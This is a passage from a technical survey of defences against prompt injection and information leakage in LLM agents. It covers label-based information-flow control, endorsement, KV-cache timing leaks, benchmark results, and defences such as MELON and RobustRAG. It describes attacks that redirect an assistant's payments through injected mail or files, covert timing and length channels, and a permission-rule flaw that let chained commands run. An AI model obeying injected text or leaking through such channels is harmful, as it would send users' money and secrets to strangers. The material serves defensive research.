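summary = quarantine("Summarise this: " + mail)
if now() - start > 30 seconds: pay_by_card() else: pay_by_transfer()
```

A long mail takes longer to summarise, so if the plan then chooses a payment method based on the time, a stranger can influence that choice by sending a longer mail. The check won't catch this if the harness labels the time as trusted. The harness could instead read the clock once, before the plan starts, or give each later reading the join of the labels of everything that has run so far.

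*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, lists several such channels. An agent can encode information in the time between calls, the length of its output, whether it makes a call at all, or which of several acceptable summaries it chooses. The design sends requests at fixed intervals and pads outputs to fixed sizes. According to the paper, this narrows the channels but can't close them.

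The server that runs the model can also break the assumption that a reply depends only on the conversation. Providers often process several customers' prompts together in a batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) shows that a tampered model architecture can let one customer's input affect another's output. The proposed defence gives each customer's input its own label and tracks the labels through the model's computation before deployment. Because these computations have few branches, the defence can prove that the inputs stay separate.

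Timing can leak information even when every reply is correct. A server saves work by keeping the results of processing a prompt and reusing them when another prompt begins with the same text. If customers share this cache, a faster response can reveal that somebody else recently sent that text. The theorem about the harness doesn't cover this, because the observer is another customer who never interacts with the agent.

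In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) define noninterference for such a cache to mean that everything other customers observe afterwards has the same distribution whether or not the text was cached. They measure leakage by an observer's "advantage", which is the probability that the observer answers "cached" when the text is cached, minus the probability that the observer answers "cached" when it isn't. The best observer's advantage equals the total variation distance between the two distributions.

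Delaying the fast response doesn't hide the reuse, because the server also starts the next requests earlier. On an idle server, reusing 1,024 tokens made all 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. With realistic traffic at up to half the server's capacity, a single test detected cached texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98.

| Repair | Remaining advantage | Cost |
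|---|---|---|
| Delay only the request that used the cache | 0.96 to 0.99 | that request is slower |
| Delay every response at random | 0.1 | average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds |
| Separate the cache by account | 0 between accounts | accounts can't reuse each other's work |
| Release every response as if no accounts shared a cache | 0, if the server meets strict timing conditions | customers gain no speed, and the server must sometimes wait |

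*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) separates cache entries by authenticated user, which removes the shared entries that cause the leak. It can also add random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, but Sun and Xiao found that these delays left an attacker with an advantage above 0.98 for texts of 1,024 tokens or more. *Mirage* (2026) offers a provable defence against an attacker who times the whole response, but it doesn't cover timing differences that come from outside this cache.

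Sun and Xiao also prove that no fix can both hide the cache perfectly and let customers benefit from each other's entries. Each customer observes their own waiting time. If a customer's observations have the same distribution with and without sharing, so does the waiting time, and sharing can't shorten the average wait.

If some leakage ε is allowed, the benefit is limited too. Suppose *k* other accounts have sent a text. Replacing it in one account changes the distribution of a customer's observations by at most ε, so replacing it in all of them changes the distribution by at most *k*ε. If waiting times never exceed *R*, the average saving is at most *Rk*ε. With a limit of 2 seconds, ten other accounts and ε = 0.001, the average saving is at most 20 milliseconds.

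Separating the cache by account is the simplest fix, but many companies run their agents for thousands of users through a single account with a model provider. The provider can't tell those users apart, so the harness has to specify which requests may share a cache.

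## What work does the guarantee forbid, and what do exceptions cost?

Most of these repairs make an agent stricter. A harness that marks more sources as untrusted or labels more messages closes some leaks, but its tools then refuse more actions the user wanted. A better harness can avoid some of these refusals. Others follow from the guarantee itself and can be avoided only by making an exception to it.

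### Labels that only rise

Joins only raise labels, so over a long run most values can become too restricted to use, a problem known as label creep. For example, if an assistant reads a stranger's mail for the third of ten requests in one conversation, it can't make a payment for any of the last seven, even if the payment has nothing to do with the mail.

Creep also happens inside data structures. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), the paper on the LLMbda calculus, traces the labels on the meeting reminder for Bob, in which only the recipient's address is untrusted. The sending tool checks the subject and body, accepts them and appends the message to a queue. The resulting queue is labelled with the join of every label inside it, so the subject and body now count as untrusted too. This reminder still goes out because the check came first. But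 a later step that reads the subject back from the queue receives it labelled untrusted, although no untrusted text has influenced it.

A harness can limit label creep by keeping untrusted data separate. FIDES does this by storing untrusted results in variables and hiding their contents from the planner (the model that chooses the next action), so the conversation keeps its old label. But the contents keep their labels too, so the payment tool would still reject an account number from a web page.

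### When the user wants the file to decide

Correctly carrying out a request like "Pay the invoice in this file" violates strict integrity, however carefully the harness keeps its labels, because the user wants the payment to depend on untrusted text. Suppose one version of the file names account A and another names account B. A correct assistant pays A in the first case and B in the second. But the two runs differ only in untrusted text, so strict integrity requires the same payment in both. An assistant that meets this requirement either pays the wrong account for one of the files or pays nobody.

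Confidentiality leads to the same conflict. An assistant can't carry out the request "Tell Bob when I'm free on Thursday" without revealing part of the user's private calendar to him.

### What enforcement costs on a benchmark

AgentDojo's banking suite gives a rough idea of how much work strict policies block. It simulates a bank account and a few files, which an agent uses through eleven tools. Its 16 user tasks and nine injected attacks make 144 task-attack pairs. Garby and colleagues ran every task and every pair three times with Randori, their LLMbda agent. They also reran CaMeL, the dual-model agent that inspired Randori, with and without its label policies.

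| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
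| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

(Some of CaMeL's attacked runs didn't finish, so its totals are lower.)

CaMeL completed a little over half as many tasks when it enforced its policies as when it didn't. Randori always enforces its policies, and on GPT-5.2 it completed twice as many tasks as the strict version of CaMeL. Across the three models, attacks succeeded in two of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs.

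However, this comparison makes Randori look better than it is, because its policies are looser, as Garby and colleagues acknowledge. Its tool for sending money requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted amount. If a plan took the plumber's fee from the mail, this policy wouldn't stop a stranger from changing the fee from 120 euros to 1,200. Randori's plans may also endorse untrusted values. Its prompt tells the model that it is in a simulated sandbox with no real money, because models otherwise often refused to write code that makes payments. A bank couldn't honestly give that prompt to an assistant that handles real money.

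The uncertainty is also large because there are only 16 tasks. On GPT-5.2, the 95% intervals run from about 56% to 94% for Randori and from 11% to 64% for CaMeL with policies on. The results are good evidence that an agent can enforce labels at every step and still be useful, but not that it can stay useful at CaMeL's level of protection.

Without endorsement, Randori completed six fewer runs on one model and five fewer on the other. (Garby and colleagues didn't run this test on GPT-5.2.) Three of the 16 tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on it, which is impossible under these policies without endorsement. Two of those three are hard for Randori even with endorsement, so the drop is smaller than the nine runs these tasks account for.

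Zhou and colleagues found a similar loss on AgentDojo's Slack suite, in which an agent reads and sends workplace messages. They gave four models one attempt at each of 21 tasks. Their Haskell system, Elba, completed 14 to 18 tasks without policies, depending on the model, and 8 to 10 with them. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 without policies and 4 to 6 with them. Elba lets the model read results and write more code as it goes, which helps explain its advantage, but it took about three times as long as CaMeL.

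### Attacks that fail without any labels

Randori's 1,296 runs, in which two attacks succeeded, are limited evidence for its labels because most of the runs couldn't have tested them. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or a file that never appears in a plan for the user's task. For instance, the user may ask for a summary of recent transactions while the injected text is an instruction to send money. Randori writes its plan before it reads any transactions, so the plan contains no payment, and the injected text couldn't add one even with every label check switched off.

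Only the other 47 pairs test the policies, because their plans already contain something the attacker could misuse. Randori resisted the attack in 421 of these 423 runs. Even a perfect score in the 141 runs on one model only supports the conclusion that Randori resists the attack in more than about 92% of such pairs, because the runs repeat the same 47 pairs.

The architecture doesn't always stop the attack in the other 97 pairs either. With CaMeL's policies off, one of these attacks succeeded against it on each model. Both times, the user had asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions, and its plan allowed the file's contents to determine which tools it used.

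Zhou and colleagues ran into a more extreme version of this problem on the Slack suite, where all four models resisted all 105 pairs in both systems, even without policies. The standard attacks couldn't show whether the policies worked, so the researchers changed Elba to simulate a model with no resistance. Whenever a model received data containing an injected instruction, the changed system removed the original task from the prompt and left only the attacker's text.

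Without policies, between 114 and 310 of 735 such attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and with policies none did. The benchmark counted 29 successes across all the runs because it treats opening a certain fixed web address as a successful attack, but Zhou and colleagues checked all 29 and found no security violation. The policies also cut the number of completed tasks from 494–558 to 294–351. These attacks test labels better than the standard ones do, because the model's own caution can't hide a gap in the policies.

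### What endorsement can and can't break

Endorsement lets a program treat an untrusted value as trusted. A plan for paying an invoice might contain these lines:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice.txt")
payee = quarantine("Find the account number: " + invoice)
pay(endorse(payee), 120)
```

The quarantined model's reply carries S and U. Endorsing it removes the U and keeps the S, so the payment tool accepts it.

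The result also keeps every mark of the program-counter label, which limits who can use the operation. If a stranger gets the quarantined model to reply with code that endorses an account number, that code runs under the label S, U, so its result is still untrusted.

This protection fails if an earlier step has already endorsed the attacker's text. Code that a model writes from that text then runs as trusted code, and its own endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues suggest a wrapper that adds an extra mark, E, to every endorsed value and refuses to endorse a value that already has one. Generated code may endorse values only through the wrapper. None of Randori's banking plans endorses a value twice, so the wrapper would not block any of them. Garby and colleagues have not yet formally defined what the wrapper guarantees.

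Endorsement deliberately weakens integrity, but it can't reveal a secret by itself. It never brings a value into view for an observer who sees every public value, trusted or not. That observer can't see a value labelled S, U before or after endorsement changes its label to S, and can see a value labelled U both before and after endorsement removes that mark. Endorsement does bring values into view for an observer who sees every trusted value, secret or not, because that observer sees values labelled S but not those labelled S, U.

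Garby and colleagues prove that the main LLMbda theorem still holds for the first kind of observer when programs use endorsement. They call this result insulated noninterference. If two starting points differ only in their secrets, their distributions over public results are compatible, no matter what strangers write or what the plan endorses.

The theorem also has a reverse version, in which an operation that releases secrets without changing trust can't weaken integrity. But neither version covers a program that both releases secrets and changes trust.

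### When a stranger's input decides what to release

A program that makes both kinds of exception can leak through their combination. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, give the example of a service that may not release new data until a certain time:

```
if request_time >= embargo_time:
    return declassify(new_data)
else:
    return old_data
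```

If the requester supplies `request_time`, anyone can get the new data early by entering a later date. Endorsing the date without checking it would make the program look secure without fixing the flaw. The service could instead endorse the date only after checking that it is in the past.

Robust declassification, as Myers and colleagues define it for programs with gaps, rules out this kind of control. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be two memories that differ in their secrets, and let *a* and *a′* be any two permitted attacks on a program *c*. The program is robust if

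$$\langle M_1, c[a]\rangle \approx \langle M_2, c[a]\rangle \;\Longrightarrow\; \langle M_1, c[a']\rangle \approx \langle M_2, c[a']\rangle$$

where ≈ means that the attacker observes the same public behaviour. If one attack can't distinguish the two memories, no other attack can. The left-hand side also requires both runs to finish, since otherwise an attack that makes the program hang would count as one that learns nothing. The program may release secrets, but an attacker who tampers with it learns no more than one who only watches.

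A password checker has to reveal whether a guess matches the stored password. An attacker could use it to learn about a different secret by substituting that secret for the password and choosing the guess. If the secret is either 2 or 3, guessing 0 reveals nothing, but guessing 2 reveals which it is. The attacker's input therefore affects what is revealed, so the program isn't robust. The typing rule of Myers and colleagues rejects it by requiring that both the released data and the decision to release it be trusted.

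That rule is too strict for some ordinary software. Myers and colleagues describe a shop that sells information and lets untrusted customers choose what to buy. A customer's choice affects which secret the shop releases, so the shop isn't robust, even though it works as intended. They let the program endorse the choice and define a weaker property, qualified robustness. This property treats each endorsed value as if it could be any value and compares the sets of possible outcomes.

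Askarov and Myers later criticised this definition. Like other properties that compare possible outcomes, it can fail when a programmer replaces a loose specification with a more definite implementation. It also places no useful constraint on servers, because a program that never finishes satisfies it automatically.

They propose tracking the attacker's knowledge directly, as the set of starting memories that fit what the attacker has observed. Suppose a program publishes whether `u > h`, where `h` is a secret equal to 7 and the attacker chooses `u`.

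| Attacker's choice of u | Published answer | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | h is at least 0 |
| 5 | no | h is at least 5 |
| 10 | yes | h is less than 10 |

The attacker can't read `h` but can choose which question about it the program answers. Askarov and Myers call this influence over what the attacker learns "attacker control", and influence over trusted data "attacker impact". An endorsement is then acceptable if it gives the attacker only the control the programmer meant to give.

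*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) adds a matching limit on endorsement. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, Bob can't read Alice's bid but may be able to submit "Alice's bid plus one". If the auctioneer's program endorses that value, Bob wins without learning any secret. The paper's transparent endorsement rule blocks this because it doesn't let a program endorse a value that the person who supplied it couldn't read. Nonmalleable information flow combines this rule with robust declassification.

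With only four labels, nonmalleable information flow would be too strict for the mail assistant. A supplier's emailed invoice is secret and untrusted, so the program is not allowed to endorse its account number, even though the supplier already knows that number. The labels would have to record who can read each message, not just whether it is secret.

Agents that answer other people's questions need to release secrets too. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who asks an agent to clean up a list that mixes real private records with invented ones. The entries the agent refuses to delete reveal which ones are real. The paper's system, FlowSeal, sends every write and share action through a check the agent can't skip. A separate model call, isolated from the conversation, judges whether the proposed output reveals a protected record.

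FlowSeal kept leakage to at most 3.3% and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. These tests didn't cover prompt injection, which Shim and colleagues exclude from their threat model. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the judging model, because a mistake by that model can still release a secret.

### Limiting how much a stranger can choose

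Another way to limit an exception is to endorse only values from a short, fixed list. If a model sorts each mail into one of four categories, its answer carries at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of a stranger's choice. Garby and colleagues show how to write such an operation:

```
t = endorse(category)
if t in ["invoice", "invitation", "complaint", "other"]: return t
else: return category
```

The program has to endorse the category before testing it. Testing an untrusted category would make the program-counter label untrusted, and an endorsement inside the branch would then have no effect. If the category isn't on the list, the endorsement operation returns the original value, which is still untrusted.

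The information that answers carry adds up over a run. Ten choices among four categories can carry 20 bits, which gives 1,048,576 combinations, enough to select any six-digit number. A plan could also ask for an account number one digit at a time. Each answer would have only ten possible values, so it would pass a check on single answers. After 18 questions, the plan would have an 18-digit account number, or about 60 bits, chosen entirely by the stranger. A useful limit has to cover the whole run, and Garby and colleagues leave a formal bound of this kind to future work.

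The number of bits doesn't measure the possible damage either. If a plan pays 1,200 euros whenever an email is "urgent", a single bit determines whether the money leaves the account.

FIDES has a similar exception for yes-or-no answers and short lists, though Costa and colleagues didn't use it in their evaluation. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether a value that passed this way was a harmless answer or a leak. In LLMbda, every exception at least appears in the program as an `endorse`.

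Short answers also leave no room for instructions. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob et al., 2025) proposes converting untrusted content into a small set of restricted data types before it reaches the model that acts on it. A planner that receives only `true` or the number 1200 receives no text that could hide an instruction. But the number can still be wrong, because an attacker could get the reading model to return 1200 instead of 120 without breaking any type rule.

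None of these limits helps much with invoices, because account numbers are neither yes-or-no answers nor items on a short list. A short-list rule would reject the endorsements that Randori's file-based tasks need.

### Asking the user

A harness can also leave the endorsement to the user. It shows the account number and the amount, and continues only if the user approves them. Prudentia, the system in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, extends FIDES this way, letting users either endorse data or approve single actions.

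The mail can then influence the payment only through what the user sees and decides. This is an improvement if the user can check the facts. Someone who remembers the plumber's quote will notice a bill for 1,200 euros, but few people will notice a wrong account number. A harness could warn the user when the account isn't the one in the address book.

Approval also works badly when requests are frequent or hard to read. Zhou and colleagues describe how Claude Code can ask a user to approve a single line that changes directory, edits a timeout in a configuration file, runs a set of tests and saves the output under a dated file name. A user who sees many of these requests may stop reading them.

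Labels can reduce the number of questions the harness asks. If the decision to pay and every argument of the payment are trusted, no stranger has influenced the payment, and the harness doesn't need to ask on that account. Zhou and colleagues mention this as a reason to keep strict policies that block a lot of honest work, since the harness can respond to a block by asking instead of refusing. With Claude Opus 4.7, Elba completed 18 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 10 with them, so it would probably have to ask in about eight.

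### An attack that matches the request

Both successful attacks on Randori used the same pair of user task and attack, run on GPT-5.2. The user asks the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a request for money. Randori's plan extracts the account number, endorses it and pays.

A check that uses only these labels cannot distinguish this attack from an honest invoice. The agent writes its plan before it reads the file, and the real and false files have the same label. If the same plan runs on both, the payment tool receives arguments with the same labels, so the check must accept both payments or refuse both. Without endorsement it refuses both, which stops the attack but also makes the task impossible.

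Garby and colleagues argue that the endorsement is legitimate because the user delegated the decision to the file. Dongol's relative integrity allows the payment for a similar reason.

Stopping this attack requires information that the labels don't contain, such as whether the bill matches an order or the user has paid this account before. Better labels could provide some of it. If suppliers signed their invoices, the harness could verify the signatures and mark only signed files as trusted for payments. The two files would then have different labels, and an ordinary check would stop the false one.

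CaMeL's original evaluation included a successful attack of the same kind, which its creators placed outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues go further and suggest that four independent systems have reached the same limit of information-flow control. However, CaMeL, FIDES and the Scala-based agent share a different failure, in which the agent quotes a hotel review word for word during a travel task and the benchmark's text search counts the quotation as a successful attack. This is mostly a scoring fault, so only two of the four systems provide evidence for a common limit, though the argument about labels doesn't depend on there being one.

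### What products use in 2026

Commercial agents commonly run in sandboxes that restrict the files and networks they can reach. Zhou and colleagues also mention that Google's Chrome browser limits which websites its agent may read or change. Claude Code combines a sandbox with permission rules that match commands against text patterns, and it may ask the user for approval. In March 2026, a fault made these rules check only the first of several commands joined by `&&`, so a forbidden command could run if it came later.

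These measures control what an agent can reach but not what influences its choices, so an assistant allowed to use the bank's website can still send money to the wrong person because of a stranger's email.

Companies also train their models to resist injected instructions. Shim and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on prompt injections about a sixth as often as a production model from four months earlier. But GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. This is one reason Zhou and colleagues tested Elba with a model that always obeys the attacker.

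Randori, whose interpreter has the machine-checked proof, is still a proof of concept. Garby and colleagues have tested it only on the banking suite, where each tool is a function that updates a simulated account.

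## Can a weaker guarantee be measured and added up?

Strict noninterference blocks tasks that users want, while sandboxes and model training leave the size of a stranger's influence unknown. Researchers have looked for methods that allow some influence but limit it or at least measure it. Several of these methods run the model more than once and compare or combine the results. We start with an older method for ordinary programs, which also uses repeated runs but gives full noninterference.

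### One copy of the agent per label

*Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) proposed running a program once for each label. Each copy receives an input only if the input's label may flow to the copy's label. Otherwise it gets a default value, such as empty text. The system takes each output from the copy with the matching label and discards the other copies' versions of it.

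The plumber example needs two copies of the assistant:

| | Trusted copy (S) | Untrusted copy (S, U) |
|---|---|---|
| Request and address book | real | real |
| Mail | empty mailbox | real |
| Payment | goes to the bank | discarded |
| Summary | discarded | goes to the user |

The payment comes from a copy that never receives the mail, so the payment's distribution is the same whatever the mail contains. This argument treats the whole agent as a black box, so it requires no labels on values inside the program and holds whatever code the model writes.

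The method can also protect against messages that make the assistant hang. In the proof by Devriese and Piessens, copies with lower labels run first and never wait for the others. The trusted copy therefore pays the plumber before the other copy opens the mail.

They also prove that a program that already satisfies noninterference, including for termination, behaves exactly as before whenever it finishes. Their proof covers a deterministic language, and the result doesn't carry over to a model that samples its replies. For example, if the user lets the assistant choose a tip, the trusted copy may pay 3 euros while the untrusted copy's summary reports a tip of 7. The harness can reduce this problem by passing the payment receipt to the untrusted copy, since trusted data is allowed to flow there.

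Secure multi-execution can't complete the task "Pay the invoice in Bob's latest email", because the trusted copy, which makes the payment, gets an empty mailbox. A label check would stop the agent with an error, but under secure multi-execution the agent continues with the default value, and the user may not learn why the invoice wasn't paid. To complete the task, the harness has to pass the account number from the untrusted copy to the trusted one, which is an endorsement.

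Exceptions like this can reopen leaks. *Tainted Secure Multi-Execution to Restrict Attacker Influence* (McCall, Bichhawat and Jia, 2023) describes a web page that may reveal which buttons a user clicks but not which keys the user presses. When the user presses a key, an attacker's script adds a button for that key to the secret copy of the page. The public copy doesn't receive the key, so the script adds every possible button there. When the user clicks the button in the secret copy, the system passes the click to the public copy, where the matching button reports the key to the attacker. McCall and colleagues prevent this by recording who added each button and not passing on clicks that involve the attacker's code.

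### Running the agent again without the request

*Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that no method, either before or during a run, can detect every violation of noninterference without raising some false alarms. This is why multi-execution changes a program's behaviour instead of raising an alarm.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) accept this limitation and build a detector, *MELON*. It runs the agent a second time with the same tool results but a neutral request in place of the user's, such as "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." If the original run is about to make a tool call that closely resembles one from the second run, MELON stops the agent. The reasoning is that an action the agent would take without the user's request probably came from the retrieved text.

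This is almost the reverse of secure multi-execution, which removes the mail and keeps the request. MELON also lets the original run read the mail, so the mail can still influence any action that passes the comparison. Suppose a message reads only "The plumber's new account number is below." The second run lacks the user's request to pay the plumber, so it may make no payment. The original run may use the new number for the requested payment, and MELON would find no match.

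On GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four fixed kinds of attack from 16.06% to 0.24%. Without attacks, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 80% to 68%. Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. MELON compares only tool calls, and 48 of these attacks achieved their goal through the text of the reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

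They also give a bound on errors. Suppose MELON uses *n* different neutral requests, averages the similarity scores, and raises an alarm above a threshold θ. If attacked runs have an expected score μ above θ, and the scores are independent, then

$$\Pr[\text{missed attack}] \le e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}$$

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and *n* = 100, the bound is about 0.0003. But μ depends on the attack, which the attacker chooses. If an attacker finds a text with an expected score of 0.3, the same inequality implies that the chance of *catching* the attack is at most 0.0003. Adding more neutral requests then makes the detector more likely to miss the attack.

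### Ten passages and a vote

Some systems can limit a stranger's influence by consulting several sources separately. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the best-matching passages into the model's prompt. A single false passage can often mislead the model. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) edited passages given to a small Llama 3.1 8B system. The system was counted as fooled in 0.4% of cases with no corrupted passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

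*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which instead gives the model one passage or small group of passages at a time and combines the answers. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote on a multiple-choice question.

Suppose ten passages produce seven votes for answer A and three for B. An attacker who rewrites one passage can at worst turn a vote for A into a vote for B, which makes the result 6 to 4. Rewriting two can make it 5 to 5. Answer A is therefore certain to survive one corrupted passage, and two if ties go to A. It would be certain to survive three only if the attacker could add votes but not remove any.

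In a search, each injected passage pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one. Xiang and colleagues therefore count only the votes of the passages that remain. If *a* of these passages vote for A and *b* for B, then *k* corrupted passages can't change the answer as long as

$$a - b > k$$

If the two lowest-ranked passages both support A, the answer passes with one injected passage, which leaves 6 votes to 3, but fails with two, which leave 5 to 3. If the three votes for B come from the three lowest-ranked passages, the answer still passes with four injected passages, which leave 6 to 0.

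This is exact noninterference against an attacker who controls at most *k* passages, provided the model always picks its most likely answer. The guarantee holds for any text the attacker could write, because each passage gets one vote regardless of what it contains.

Free text is harder to vote on, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG counts each keyword at most once per answer, keeps the frequent ones, and has the model write a final answer from those alone. Suppose the system keeps keywords that appear in at least three answers, and one passage is corrupted. If "Everest" appears in seven of the answers from the other passages, "Nepal" in two and "Fuji" in none, then "Everest" is always kept and "Fuji" never is. The attacker can control only whether "Nepal" is kept. The certification procedure runs the model on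 both possible lists and reports the worse result.

On questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. RobustRAG certified a correct answer despite a corrupted passage for 38% of the questions, while the ordinary system had no certified answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) objects that reducing answers to keywords loses information, and samples smaller sets of documents according to how reliable they are. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines numerical representations of sampled texts instead of counting words.

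Voting doesn't help the assistant pay an invoice, because only one email contains the account number. Voting also works only if the number of passages the attacker controls is limited. A search engine may limit this number, but anyone can send a user ten emails and get ten votes.

### A limit on what one input can change

Differential privacy allows any single input some influence but puts a number on it. Researchers developed it for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. Let *x* and *x′* be two sets of inputs that differ in one item, such as one person's record or one email. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every event *E*,

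$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(x') \in E]$$

With ε = 0, the item has no influence. With ε = 1, changing the item can multiply the probability of an event by at most about 2.7. The inequality limits both what an observer can learn about the item and how much the item's author can influence the result.

A vote can satisfy this condition if the system chooses randomly, with a preference for answers that have more votes. One standard method picks each answer with a probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon v/2}$, where *v* is its number of votes. With ε = 1, the ten passages give these results:

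| Votes for A and B | Chance of A, ordinary majority | Chance of A, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 3 | 100% | 88% |
| 6 to 4 | 100% | 73% |
| 5 to 5 | depends on the tie rule | 50% |
| 4 to 6 | 0% | 27% |

In an ordinary majority vote, one passage has no influence when the lead is large but may decide the answer when the vote is close. In the random vote, every passage always has some influence, but never more than the limit. The drawback is that the system picks the less popular answer 12% of the time even when nobody attacks.

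A language model doesn't satisfy a useful version of this condition by default. If a stranger's email raises the probability of a wrong payment from one in a million to 0.35, ε must be at least about 12.8. A small ε would also prevent the model from paying invoices correctly, because changing the one email that contains an invoice should be able to change the payee completely. Differential privacy suits tasks that combine many inputs, and if an attacker controls *k* of them, the limit is *k*ε instead of ε.

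### Measuring influence inside the model

Geometric Information Flow (GIF), the method Štorek and colleagues used to measure the influence of an instruction hidden in a CV, is meant to measure how much influence a span of the prompt, such as one email, actually has on a model's output. It defines this influence by what would happen if random noise *U* of variance τ were added to the numbers that represent the span's tokens. The influence is the mutual information between *U* and the next token *Y*, which measures how much can be learned about the noise from the token.

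The exact value is too expensive to compute, so GIF replaces the model near the current prompt with a simpler linear one. It finds how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to small changes in different directions. If the sensitivities are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the score is

$$\mathrm{GIF}(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log(1 + \tau\lambda_i)$$

Štorek and colleagues prove, with a proof checked in Lean, that the score is "locally sound":

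$$I(U;Y) \le \mathrm{GIF}(\tau) + o(\tau) \qquad \text{as } \tau \to 0$$

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ, so when the noise is small enough, the score doesn't noticeably understate the influence. The theorem assumes that the model behaves smoothly near the prompt, and it covers only one prompt, one span and one output position. It gives no rule for adding up scores over a whole tool call or several steps.

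An attacker chooses whole tokens rather than adding small noise to a model's internal numbers, and replacing "dinner" with "pay" swaps one vector for a quite different one. A low score for one email therefore doesn't limit the effect another email could have.

GIF still works well as a detector. In one test, an agent emailed the wrong contents to the attacker's address, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF traced 31% of the information in the address to the injected text. It can also pick out the most influential parts of a long run for another model to evaluate. With this help, the small model Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on two sets of prompt injections at less than an eightieth of the cost.

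These results rely on ranking the parts of a prompt, which needs less precision than a bound does. GIF estimates its scores by random sampling. At the most precise setting tested, the estimates were off by about 36% overall, although they ranked the tokens almost perfectly. Štorek and colleagues also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could stand in for one about 200 times larger with almost no loss in detection. But the theorem applies to the model that GIF analyses, so a score from the small model isn't a bound for the large one.

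A harness could use such measurements to reduce label creep. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* proposes passing on only the labels of inputs that influenced an output. If the harness drops the label U whenever the measured influence is low, more payments go through, but the noninterference proof no longer applies. Influence below the cutoff then enters trusted data without a label and can build up over many steps.

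### Fifty small shifts

Suppose we could prove that no mail shifts the distribution of a single tool call by more than 0.01 in total variation distance. An agent that makes fifty calls could still be far from safe, and how far depends on what the 0.01 bound covers.

Compare two runs with the same request but different mail. We can pair the two runs so that they make the same choice as often as their distributions allow. A distance of 0.01 means that they can agree on a call with probability 0.99. If the bound holds after every possible history, the chance that they agree on all fifty calls is at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. The distance between the complete runs is therefore at most

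$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{50} \approx 0.395$$

An agent can reach this limit. Suppose it never pays the stranger after a harmless mail, but after the stranger's mail it pays with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of the other steps. The stranger then gets at least one payment in 39.5% of runs.

Now suppose the bound holds only on average over the histories that can lead to a step. After some histories, the shift may then be larger than 0.01. The two runs must still differ for the first time at some particular step, and for each step the chance of this is at most 0.01. Adding these chances gives

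$$50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$$

This limit can be reached too. Suppose the stranger's mail makes the agent send one wrong payment in half of all runs, equally often at each of the fifty steps. Each step then has a 1% chance of a wrong payment. But if the first 49 steps pass without a wrong payment, the chance at the last step is 0.01/0.51, or almost 2%, so the stronger assumption fails.

Longer runs need much smaller bounds per step. With a bound of 0.01 per step and the stronger assumption, the limit after 500 steps is above 0.99. A bound of 0.0002 per step is enough to keep the total over fifty steps below 0.01. An exact guarantee doesn't weaken as steps are added, because the shift at each step is zero.

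Small shifts don't always add up so quickly. If a mail changes a choice between card and bank transfer from 50–50 to 51–49, each step also shifts by 0.01. But after fifty independent choices, the total distance is only about 0.06, because ordinary variation between runs hides most of the change. The wrong payments add up faster because they never happen after a harmless mail, so a single one distinguishes the runs.

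Differential privacy excludes that faster case because it doesn't allow an impossible event to become possible. The ε values of successive steps add up, so fifty steps with ε = 0.02 together satisfy the condition with ε = 1. Each step can shift by at most 0.01, and a standard result implies that all fifty together can shift by at most about 0.06. A proof for an agent could use this only if every step satisfied the condition for every history.

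### When the attacker picks the sample

All these sums need a bound for the worst mail at each step, which an average over test mails can't provide. Testing even a single mail takes many runs. If the assistant makes no wrong payment in 300 independent runs with the same prompt, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of one is below 1%. The result doesn't cover the next mail or a different history. Li and colleagues likewise point out that an audit of a tool's description can't list every situation in which an agent might use the tool.

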